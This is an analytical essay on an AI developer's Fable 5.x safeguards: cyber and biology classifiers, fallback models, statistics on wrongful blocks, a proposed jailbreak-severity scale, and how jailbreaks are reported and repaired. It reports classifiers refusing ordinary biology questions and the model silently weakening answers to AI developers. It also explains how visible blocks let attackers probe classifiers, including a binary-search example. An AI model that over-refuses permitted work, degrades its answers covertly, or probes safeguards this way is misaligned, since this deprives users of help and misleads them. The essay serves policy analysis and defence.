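Capability results in Anthropic's system card help to explain this choice. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, the version without Fable's cyber safeguards, on about 830 entry points into open-source programs. Mythos 5.1 found a vulnerability in 78.7% of trials, compared with 80.0% for Mythos 5 and 79.4% for Claude Opus 5, a less restricted model that already allowed searches of source code. The models differed much more in their ability to exploit vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.1 took full control of a program's execution on 17 targets, Mythos 5 on 13 and Opus 5 on 4. In another test, which used known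 crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 98% of trials, Mythos 5 in 88% and Opus 5 in 52%.

These results suggest that choosing Fable 5.1 over Opus 5 adds little to a general user's ability to find vulnerabilities, at least on targets like these. The uplift is much larger for exploit writing, so it makes sense to keep blocking that. The tests are less informative about the rare, very complex vulnerabilities that worried Anthropic in July, because an average over 830 entry points could hide a large difference on the hardest few.

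The system card attributes the wide safety margin to the model's increased cyber capabilities. In the calculation above, a model that writes better exploits raises $D$, the damage from a miss, so the operator should start blocking requests at a lower probability of harm. Anthropic says it will keep the wide margin while it works to make the classifiers more robust and reduce false positives. The model is still in the lower of Anthropic's two cyber risk tiers, but the company says the model is approaching the upper tier, which covers models that can carry out complete cyber operations on their own.

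Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, even though the system card describes its margin as wider. "Wider" probably means wider than Opus 5's margin, because the statement comes just after a comparison with Opus 5, whose safeguards trigger less often. A better classifier can also have a wide margin and wrongly block fewer requests if it scores most harmless requests near zero, because few of them will then fall inside the margin even when the threshold is low.

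Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards follow the two-stage design of January 2026, and some of the change was in how Anthropic trained the classifier. It collected harmful cyber exchanges, rewrote them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and repeatedly added attacks from automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works on its own, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

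The Amazon researchers behind the June bypass had mainly got Fable to identify vulnerabilities. If they were working with source code, which Anthropic's account does not specify, the new rules would have permitted most of those answers in September. Gray Swan's automated attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify known vulnerabilities and write inputs that demonstrated some of them. Anthropic did not count this as a failure because its current policy permits both.

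This means Anthropic would have to relabel the examples from the June repair under the September rules before reusing them, as Meta and Pinterest do with old moderation labels after a policy change. Without relabeling, some examples would train the classifier to block work that is now permitted, and a regression test based on them would count it as a failure when the classifier correctly allowed that work.

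### Protection that depends on the fallback model

Anthropic says Fable 5.1's classifiers trigger so consistently on cyber tests that the model performs almost identically to Opus 4.8, and it had reached a similar conclusion about Fable 5. The safeguards therefore limit an attacker to roughly the help that Opus 4.8 would give, and Opus 4.8 has to be safe enough to answer the requests that Fable may not. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. An operator that checks only whether a classifier flags a request would count these cases as successes, even though the attacker completed the task.

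The fallback also affects legitimate work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests programming through a command line, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. paddo attributes the difference of 5.1 percentage points to cyber safeguards affecting tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic says more cautiously that interventions probably lowered Fable's scores.

If the safeguards caused the whole difference, they affected at least 5.1% of the tasks. That minimum assumes that Mythos would have solved every affected task and Opus 4.8 solved none. If Opus was only 25 percentage points worse on the affected tasks, those tasks made up about a fifth of the benchmark. Part of the difference could also be chance. Anthropic gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model on a related benchmark for scientific work.

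### What the 60% fall in interventions measures

The introduction to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the new cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. A later passage instead says users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) makes the second claim, but about "some users".

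These measurements differ because interventions include correct blocks. Anthropic also says part of the fall comes from allowing vulnerability discovery, a rule change that reduces interventions even if the classifier is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times and the new ones intervene 40 times over the same number of sessions. If 10 of the interventions were correct both before and after, and all the newly permitted requests now get through, the improvement on other harmless work depends on how many of the original 100 interventions concerned vulnerability discovery.

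| Old interventions on newly permitted work | Wrongful blocks of other work, before | Wrongful blocks of other work, after | Fall in wrongful blocks of other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 30 | 63% |
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| 50 | 40 | 30 | 25% |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 0% |

The 60% fall is consistent with a much better classifier or with no improvement. Anthropic could find out whether the classifier improved by running the old and new versions on the same stored requests and applying the September rules to both.

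Separate evidence suggests that the classifier improved. In Anthropic's test on purely defensive coding sessions, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer sessions than Fable 5. Most of that work, such as patching known vulnerabilities and responding to incidents, was already in the benign category in July. Fable 5.1 also resisted Anthropic's automated attacker about as well as Fable 5, whereas a classifier that had only become more lenient would probably have done worse.

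Anthropic compares interventions with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which would normally mean those in use since July. Those safeguards flagged more routine coding than the June version did. If the July repair had raised interventions from 100 to 125, for example, a 60% fall would bring them to 50, which is 50% below the level at launch.

Customers may care more about how often they are interrupted than about whether Anthropic reduced the interruptions by rewriting a rule or retraining a classifier. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic and its outside reviewers need to know the cause of the reduction, because a rule change lets through work that the company once considered too risky, while a more accurate classifier reduces interruptions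 without accepting that risk.

### Fable 5.2 and other ways to narrow the block

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and kept the same arrangement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong cyber safeguards on Fable and an application process, which Anthropic had recently expanded, for organisations that need Mythos for defensive work.

Anthropic has also tried giving people the results of a powerful model without direct access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that a user who can receive only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to steer the model towards an attack. Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests patches for people to review, works this way and has used Mythos 5.1 since September. This approach reduces the need to infer users' intentions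 with a classifier, but it suits only tasks whose useful output a company can specify in advance. A penetration tester exploring an unfamiliar system, for example, still needs direct access to the model.

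## The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale and the reporting of jailbreaks

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the Amazon bypass of Fable 5 was. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Anthropic said only "verbal evidence" supported the report, while officials stressed that it came from a highly credible partner. Neither side could cite an accepted measure of severity. When Fable returned in July, Anthropic published an early draft of such a measure, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing.

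### From four scores to one level

Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes. The first two describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause harm.

| Axis | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing tools offer | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
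| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works with one prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or almost as easy to find as if it were |

Capability gain concerns hacking skill and is scored up to 4, with lower scores for output that an expert has to sort through to find the few usable parts. Ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models, and assessors score it as if the attacker already had the technique.

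If $G$, $B$, $W$ and $D$ are the four scores in the order of the table, the initial level is

$$L_0 = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } G = 0 \\ \text{band}(G + B + W + D) & \text{if } G > 0 \end{cases}$$

The bands run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times as serious as the one below. For example, a publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while getting the model to produce a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

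If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, scoring stops because the other axes no longer matter. For example, a public prompt that works on the first try against a hundred targets adds no danger if a free scanner can do the same thing.

Reviewers may raise the initial level but not lower it. They might raise it if one output is dangerous enough by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with other unfixed ones. The ban on lowering the level prevents a company under commercial pressure from explaining away a high score, although the company could still score the axes low initially.

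### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free logging component used in much software. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* estimates that 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable when researchers discovered it in November 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find this flaw in December 2021, and assumes no other tool could find it then.

Suppose assessors give the jailbreak 4 points for capability gain and a total of 5 on the other axes, for a score of 9. If someone used the same jailbreak today and the model found Log4Shell in exactly the same way, the other axes could still total 5. But every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain would be 0 and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

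By contrast, the flaw's score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws, has not fallen. Oracle lists a base score of 10.0, the maximum, because an attacker can take over a vulnerable system through the network without logging in. That is still true of any unpatched machine. A CVSS base score describes how dangerous a flaw is to the software that contains it, whereas a CJS level describes how much a jailbroken model adds to what attackers can already do.

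A CJS level therefore needs a date, and assessors have to revisit it. It can also rise over time. A jailbreak that took months to find scores zero for discoverability, but better attack tools can later make it much easier to find. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, two months after developing a new automated method.

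Experience with CVSS also shows that severity is a poor guide to urgency. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. Many severe flaws are never exploited. Security teams now also use EPSS, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. US federal agencies have replaced CVSS-based deadlines with a decision procedure that considers more context.

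The CJS scale partly allows for this, since ease of weaponization and discoverability both affect how likely an attack is. But none of the axes measures whether attackers are already using the jailbreak, even though Anthropic's own example of the most severe class is a jailbreak in active use against power grids or banks. Reviewers would have to use their discretion to account for active use. Resilient Cyber also points out that the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's systems than in a customer service chatbot.

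### Choosing the baseline

Capability gain depends on what counts as an existing tool. Anthropic includes scanners, public exploit code and other AI models, even weaker ones. The developer running the comparison decides which models to test and how much effort to put into each. If it gives a rival's model expert guidance and hundreds of attempts, that model will match more of the jailbroken output, and the jailbreak will look less serious. An outside assessor could limit this discretion by fixing the list of models, the number of attempts and the amount of human help in advance.

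Assessors can also underrate a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Suppose one technique unlocks three equally capable models. If each company counts the other two jailbroken models as existing tools, all three will find that the technique adds no capability, and none will treat it as serious. To avoid this, assessors should count only what other companies' models can do with their safeguards working. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

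The baseline also rises whenever a company releases a stronger model. This makes sense for deciding whether to withdraw one model, because withdrawal achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But because each company compares itself with an increasingly capable industry, the total danger can grow while every new jailbreak scores zero. Mitchell writes that a technique can count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attack needs, so a model that matches existing tools at a hundredth of the cost should not score zero.

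### Adding factors that multiply

The expected harm from a jailbreak is roughly a product. If twice as many attackers obtain it and each can hit twice as many targets, the harm is about four times as great. Adding scores can still be correct if they are logarithms of the underlying quantities $g$, $b$, $w$ and $d$:

$$\log(g \cdot b \cdot w \cdot d) = \log g + \log b + \log w + \log d$$

Anthropic calls its scale "logarithmic in spirit", so adding the scores across axes is reasonable if one point represents the same multiple on every axis. There is little evidence on whether it does.

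Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4 and each point triples the harm. Jailbreak X gives expert-level help but is narrow, difficult to use and secret, so it scores 4 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 5. Jailbreak Y gives slight help with everything to anyone who copies a public prompt, so it scores 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. The eight-point difference would make Y about 6,600 times as harmful as X. That could be right if thousands of people use Y to commit small crimes, but not if X lets one skilled team shut down a power grid. Reviewers could raise X's score, but they would then be relying on their own judgment instead of the formula in the case that matters most.

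CVSS combines multiplication and addition. Version 3.1 multiplies four factors to measure how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw:

$$E = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

These are the access the attacker needs, the complexity of the attack, the privileges required and whether a user has to take part. For Log4Shell, $E = 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 3.9$. The formula then adds an impact score of about 6.0, multiplies the sum by 1.08 and caps the result at 10. If the attacker needed physical access to the machine, $AV$ would fall to 0.20 and $E$ to 0.9, but the flaw would still score 7.6. A flaw with no impact scores zero however easy it is to exploit, just as a jailbreak with no capability gain does under CJS.

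Because of the zero rule, a one-point change in capability gain, the most disputed score, can decide the whole CJS rating. If a new public tool reduced Y's capability gain from 1 to 0, Y would drop from 13 points to CJS-0. By Anthropic's account, weaker models could reproduce everything the Amazon researchers obtained, which would make their bypass CJS-0. An assessor who suspected that the technique would also unlock stronger abilities could have given it 1 for capability gain and then scored the other three axes.

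### Who does the scoring

A company that scores jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in low scores, especially after a government has withdrawn a model over a jailbreak. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale will lack credibility if it is owned by the companies whose models are being scored. Software vendors often score flaws in their own products too, but an outside organisation, FIRST, maintains CVSS, and anyone can check a score against the public description of the flaw. A CJS level is harder to check because publishing the prompt would make the jailbreak more dangerous.

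Anthropic could show confidential reports to outside experts. It did so informally in June, according to a news report quoted by Willison, when it gave the security expert Katie Moussouris a copy of the White House's report on the Fable jailbreak to appraise. She said Anthropic was not paying her. But a company that picks its own reviewer for each dispute can pick a sympathetic one, so a standing panel would be more convincing.

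CNAS wants two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, to assess jailbreaks instead. Three of its four axes (universality, unlocks and diffusion) overlap with Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single message, a long conversation or an extended task the model carries out by itself. Depth would be a useful addition to the CJS scale, since a technique that stops working after one answer helps much less with a complete cyberattack.

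Resilient Cyber favours merging the work with AIVSS, a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities from the software security organisation OWASP. AIVSS was at version 0.8 in mid-2026 and covers more than jailbreaks, including corrupted training data. The article's author is a founding member of the project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so AI companies would have input there too.

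In late November 2026, Anthropic still called the CJS scale an early draft. Its *Security* news page lists no revision between August and 2 December, and no other developer or government appears to have publicly adopted the scale.

### From report to repair

Anthropic opened a programme for reporting possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. It runs on HackerOne, a website companies use to receive reports of security flaws. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. A useful report includes the exact prompts, the full answers, the product and model version, and the date. Without these, the company cannot tell whether it has reproduced the same problem.

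Reproducing a jailbreak can take many attempts because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If a technique works 5% of the time, someone who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing no success and wrongly dismissing the report. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 59 attempts. The team should also try variants, as CNAS recommends, since the reporter may have found only one version of a broader technique.

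To score the jailbreak, the team needs to run two tests on other models. The first gives them the same task without the jailbreak to measure the baseline. The second uses the jailbreak itself to check whether other companies have the same weakness and need a warning.

Retraining a classifier takes time, so a company should first respond to a severe jailbreak with a temporary block. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. CNAS's list of possible responses includes limiting access to only users with verified identities and, at the extreme, withdrawing the model from the public. A temporary rule that blocks a broad range of similar requests may also stop much legitimate work, so the company should set a date for removing it. Once the block is in place, the company can generate variants of the reported attack and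 retrain the classifier on them.

The retest has to cover more than the reported technique. That technique is the only one for which Anthropic published a block rate after the June repair. The company should also add the original prompts to the stored attacks it reruns after every model update, because a fix can stop working.

iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a researcher's account that he and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT team found seven jailbreaks for large language models, two of which worked on Claude. He says that Anthropic marked his reports as "resolved", but that the same prompts still worked when he later retried one of the jailbreaks, called Inception, and that the company did not reply to him. This is only his side, and his examples of dangerous answers concern firebombs, drugs and uranium enrichment, so they are not evidence about the cyber classifiers.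 Still, a company could easily check such a claim by rerunning the stored prompts, and it could avoid many of these disputes by telling people who report jailbreaks which version it had retested.

The last step is to warn others. Besides telling the US government about significant jailbreaks, Anthropic has promised to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. It will also take part in a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. These promises do not mention warning other AI developers directly.

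### Why a jailbreak is harder to patch than a bug

A programmer can often fix a software bug by correcting a few lines of code, then test that the faulty input no longer causes harm. A jailbreak usually has no faulty line to correct, because the model and its classifiers learned from examples how to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. An attacker can also phrase the same request in endless ways. Resilient Cyber describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Companies can still make successful prompts hard to find, since the proof does not imply that finding one must be easy.

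Some jailbreaks also exploit an ability that users need. In June, Willison quoted an argument that the Amazon prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that removing the ability behind them would make the model worse at fixing bugs. A classifier can block such requests without removing the ability, but it will also block defenders who make them.

A company that runs its AI model on its own servers can update the safeguards for all users at once, an advantage most software makers lack. The Log4Shell vulnerability, for example, remained dangerous after the patch was released because thousands of organisations had to install the patch themselves.

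A developer cannot update its competitors' models, which may have the same weakness because developers train them on similar text and in similar ways. CERT/CC, part of Carnegie Mellon, coordinates reports of software flaws that involve more than one company. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) warned that a jailbreak called Inception and another technique affected several AI services. The title of Cyber Security News' *New Inception Jailbreak Attack Bypasses ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, & Copilot* lists five of them. Other jailbreaks transfer poorly, as the tests on successive Gemma models showed, so the only way to find out whether a jailbreak works on another model is to try it.

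Outsiders may also struggle to learn whether a company has fixed a jailbreak. In a separate note for CERT/CC, Cullen writes that OpenAI had mitigated a ChatGPT jailbreak reported to it in December 2024, but the note's vendor table lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown".

### Bounties, secrecy and legal protection

Bug bounties were designed for software flaws that a company can fix one at a time. For this reason, OpenAI excluded jailbreaks when it opened its general bounty programme in 2023. It later created separate bounties for the most dangerous jailbreaks. In 2025 it offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Participants had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings.

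Such secrecy keeps a working jailbreak away from attackers, but it may also prevent the finder from warning other developers or publicly disputing the company's view of how serious the jailbreak is. Disclosure terms could address both concerns by letting researchers share details immediately with affected developers and a government testing centre, and publish a general account once the company has fixed the problem or a deadline has passed. Publishing the exact prompts would still be risky if the fix covered only some variants of the jailbreak.

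*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports about many kinds of flaw, not just conventional security bugs, and would protect people who report in good faith. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company it might affect. This would address the problem that Inception posed, and CERT/CC already does some of this coordination.

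Researchers need protection because testing a jailbreak usually breaks a company's terms of service. The company could close their accounts, and in the United States they might also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under that law for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and it was written for research on security flaws, so a researcher who gets a chatbot to describe a weapon cannot be sure it applies.

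*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules and not to suspend their accounts. The promise not to suspend accounts is harder to keep for cyber and biological misuse, because a good-faith tester and an attacker can send identical prompts. Registering testers beforehand would help the company tell them apart, but it would exclude people who find a jailbreak by accident. The company could let those people appeal a suspension to someone outside the enforcement team, who would compare their report with the account's history.

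## Claude Fable 5's biology block and the researchers it turned away

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards sent almost every biology question to a weaker model, including questions answered in school textbooks. Anthropic narrowed this block in August, but professional biologists still could not use Fable for most of their research. In June, the company also briefly weakened Fable's answers to some AI developers without telling them.

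### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic gave two reasons for no longer relying on such a narrow block. It worried that well-resourced groups would use the model for highly risky research, and its models had become better at practical scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Anthropic had not trained its models for this task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

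Anthropic distinguishes two levels of danger. At the lower level, a model can significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. At the higher level, it can replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new one. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached only the lower level, partly because it was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious mistakes. The company said this judgment was much less clear than for previous models.

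The strongest evidence that the model might be near the higher level came from an exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models, and every pair had access to Mythos 5. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. After 16 hours, two of the three generalist pairs had produced better plans than all three specialist pairs. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. However, no pair worked without the model, so the specialists may have had little advantage at this task to begin with. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, which suggests a very large speed-up even if the estimates were several times too high.

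A classifier cannot separate harmful biology from legitimate biology by topic. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes researchers who tried to hide the purpose of their work. Their requests reached Claude through a platform serving many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. A single request of this kind can look legitimate. This supports a broad block, but it also supports reviewing whole accounts, because a broad block stops the honest scientists on the same platform too.

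### Harmless questions and lost research

The day after the launch, a journalist asked Fable "What is protein?" and the system switched to Opus 4.8. The same question worked by the time the journalist's article, *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, appeared in Understanding AI. thezvi found that Fable could not answer questions about its own system card. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that harmless requests stopped some users' sessions mid-task. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

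Someone who asks what a protein is loses almost nothing when the request goes to Opus instead of Fable, because Opus can answer that, but professionals lose more. In a blind comparison of molecular biology hypotheses, Anthropic's scientists preferred those from Mythos 5 to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Fable has the same underlying model as Mythos, so a biologist whose request goes to Opus will often get weaker hypotheses.

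Some researchers stopped asking Fable for help. One, who works on language models for genomes, wrote in a comment on natolambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that they would not even try to talk to it. Such complaints are not limited to Fable. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a first-person account on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether models could recognise good intentions. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user of OpenAI's tools describes more than a year of unpredictable refusals of routine biology tasks. These accounts come from people who were annoyed enough to write, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

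Anthropic launched anyway, arguing that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable for everyone by weeks or months. thezvi likewise argues that, in practice, a delay would have left users with Opus for all their requests instead of only some. Biologists could still do everything they could the week before, and programmers could start using Fable immediately.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the block took something away from researchers, but a weaker one to the complaint that Anthropic could have set up a way to admit known researchers by launch day. In June the company promised access for some biomedical researchers within weeks, and in September it reported that it had enrolled the first participants in its verification programme for life scientists.

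### The August revision

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new version of the biology classifier, which had taken several weeks to make:

1. The company rewrote the classifier constitution and described harmless uses in detail, so that the classifier would allow them.
2. Experts inside and outside Anthropic commented on the changes.
3. Anthropic produced new training data from the revised constitution.
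4. It retrained the classifier on these data.
5. It checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful requests and dual-use research, and that it let more harmless requests through.

Fable could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and support doctors with more of their clinical work. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a fallback model, which by then was Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Anthropic considered Opus 5 safe for this role because it is less skilled in biology than Fable.

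In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The company attributes this to a narrower safety margin and a classifier better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. These two changes have different effects on safety. Suppose a classifier's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for harmless biology questions and 3 for harmful ones. The first row of the table represents a launch version that flags 90% of harmless questions. The other two rows represent versions that flag 85% fewer harmless questions than that.

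| Version | Harmless questions flagged | Harmful questions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 90% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Same classifier, higher cutoff | 13.5% | about 1 in 35 |
| Better classifier (mean of 5 for harmful questions), higher cutoff | 13.5% | about 1 in 20,000 |

An 85% fall in fallbacks could therefore leave very different amounts of protection in place. False negative rates for the old and new versions would show which row is closer to the truth, but Anthropic does not give them in its announcement. It says only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on the content it should block.

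The miss rate became more important in September, when Anthropic released the more capable Fable 5.1, because a missed dual-use request could now do more damage. Anthropic kept the same biology safeguards because it judged, with some uncertainty, that the new model was still below the higher danger level. Letting through more questions about symptoms or school biology adds little risk even with a stronger model.

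### Two meanings of 85%

The August figure covers all biology-related fallbacks, including correct ones. In September, Anthropic described the improvement differently, saying that the safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If professional research requests still fall back as often as before, and $s$ is their share of the original fallbacks, an 85% fall for elementary questions reduces all biology fallbacks by

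$$0.85 \times (1 - s)$$

| Share of launch fallbacks from professional research | Fall for elementary questions | Fall for all biology |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 85% |
| 10% | 85% | 77% |
| 30% | 85% | 60% |
| 50% | 85% | 43% |

Both statements can be true if nearly all the original fallbacks came from elementary questions. This is plausible, since far more people ask about their health than about molecular design. Otherwise, Fable must also have started answering many professional requests, or Anthropic must have measured the two figures on different requests.

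Neither figure measures the change in a user's total fallbacks. If biology caused half of them, an 85% fall in biology fallbacks would reduce the total by about 43%. For a virologist, the total could stay almost the same.

### Hidden limits on AI development

Anthropic's launch announcement listed three areas covered by Fable's classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever one of these classifiers caused a fallback. The system card added a fourth area, the development of frontier language models, including training infrastructure and AI chip design. Anthropic has since rewritten that passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original.

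Fable would still answer requests in this area, but less effectively, and the user would not know. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by changing the prompt, adding numbers to the model's activations to steer its behaviour, or fine-tuning a small part of the model. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The effect on those organisations could have been large. If they sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have been affected (0.03 divided by 0.1). If they sent ten times the average, the share would still have been about 3%.

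Anthropic said it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally strong safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected the developers it worried about most to ignore the ban. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. thezvi thought Anthropic was entitled to withhold this help for commercial or safety reasons, but not to do so secretly.

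Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic backed down. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers using Fable through the API, the interface for other software, would receive a reason for the refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. natolambert argued that academics and non-profit researchers should have had access without the safeguards from the start.

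### What a visible block tells an attacker

Anthropic had hidden the safeguard because attackers can probe a visible one. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) explains that many automated jailbreaks depend on feedback from each attempt. The UK AI Security Institute's method from February, for example, relies on knowing whether the classifier flagged each prompt.

A simplified example shows how much this feedback helps an attacker. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 versions of a request, ordered from clearly allowed to clearly forbidden, and wants to find where blocking starts. With a visible block, the attacker can test the middle version, discard half of the list and repeat, which takes about 10 requests. Suppose instead that the safeguard only makes answers slightly worse, and the attacker can tell a weakened answer from a normal one 60% of the time. Being 95% sure at each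 step would take about 65 independent answers, or about 650 in total. Like the randomised spam filters that Lowd and Meek considered, the hidden safeguard lengthens the search but doesn't prevent it. An attacker who has never seen Fable's full-strength answers might do worse than 60%.

An operator can aim a hidden safeguard at fewer requests because it is harder to probe. A visible one needs a wider margin, and Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible would cause more false positives while it improved the classifiers. A reader who commented on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* had already been downgraded after asking Fable to check and correct the mathematics in a published machine learning paper. The answer was good enough that the reader would not have noticed the switch without being notified.

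Legitimate users also learn from visible blocks to avoid certain words. thezvi quotes an interpretability researcher, who studies the inner workings of models, as saying that Fable helped as long as he kept adding "for safety reasons" and never wrote "improve". Another user said they had removed all mentions of red-teaming and adversaries from their work. thezvi suspected that both were mostly joking, but attackers could use the same feedback to evade the blocks.

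Hiding a safeguard prevents users from reporting its mistakes. After the reversal, Anthropic asked people to report wrongful fallbacks through feedback buttons and an appeal form. Nobody could have used these to report a downgrade they couldn't see. The company could still have checked the flagged requests itself, since 0.03% of traffic in the running example is 3,000 requests a day, few enough to label. But outsiders could not have checked the company's figures or noticed if the safeguard gradually began to affect other work.

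Secrecy also affects people whose requests never trigger the safeguard. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that many AI safety researchers could not tell whether their own work would count as frontier development, so they hesitated to use Fable at all. thezvi argues that openly downgrading 0.3% of queries would be better than having users worry about 3% of them. These numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning is sound as long as the fallback model is useful. A researcher who sees a downgrade can check the answer, rephrase the question or use another model, while one who suspects a hidden downgrade has to doubt every disappointing answer.

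*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises but does not settle the question of why, if hiding a safeguard makes it more robust, Anthropic didn't also hide its safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse could be more dangerous. One good reason not to hide them is that a false positive would give a doctor or security engineer a deliberately worse answer that looked like Fable's best.

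### What a fair measure would count

Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the scope of its rules. By that definition, sending a vaccine researcher's virology question to Opus is not a false positive, because the rules cover virology, but the researcher loses the same help as if it were. A fair measure would therefore include separate rates for harmless requests that the classifier blocks by mistake and those it blocks because the rules require it. Retraining can reduce the first rate, but reducing the second takes a change of rules or verified access.

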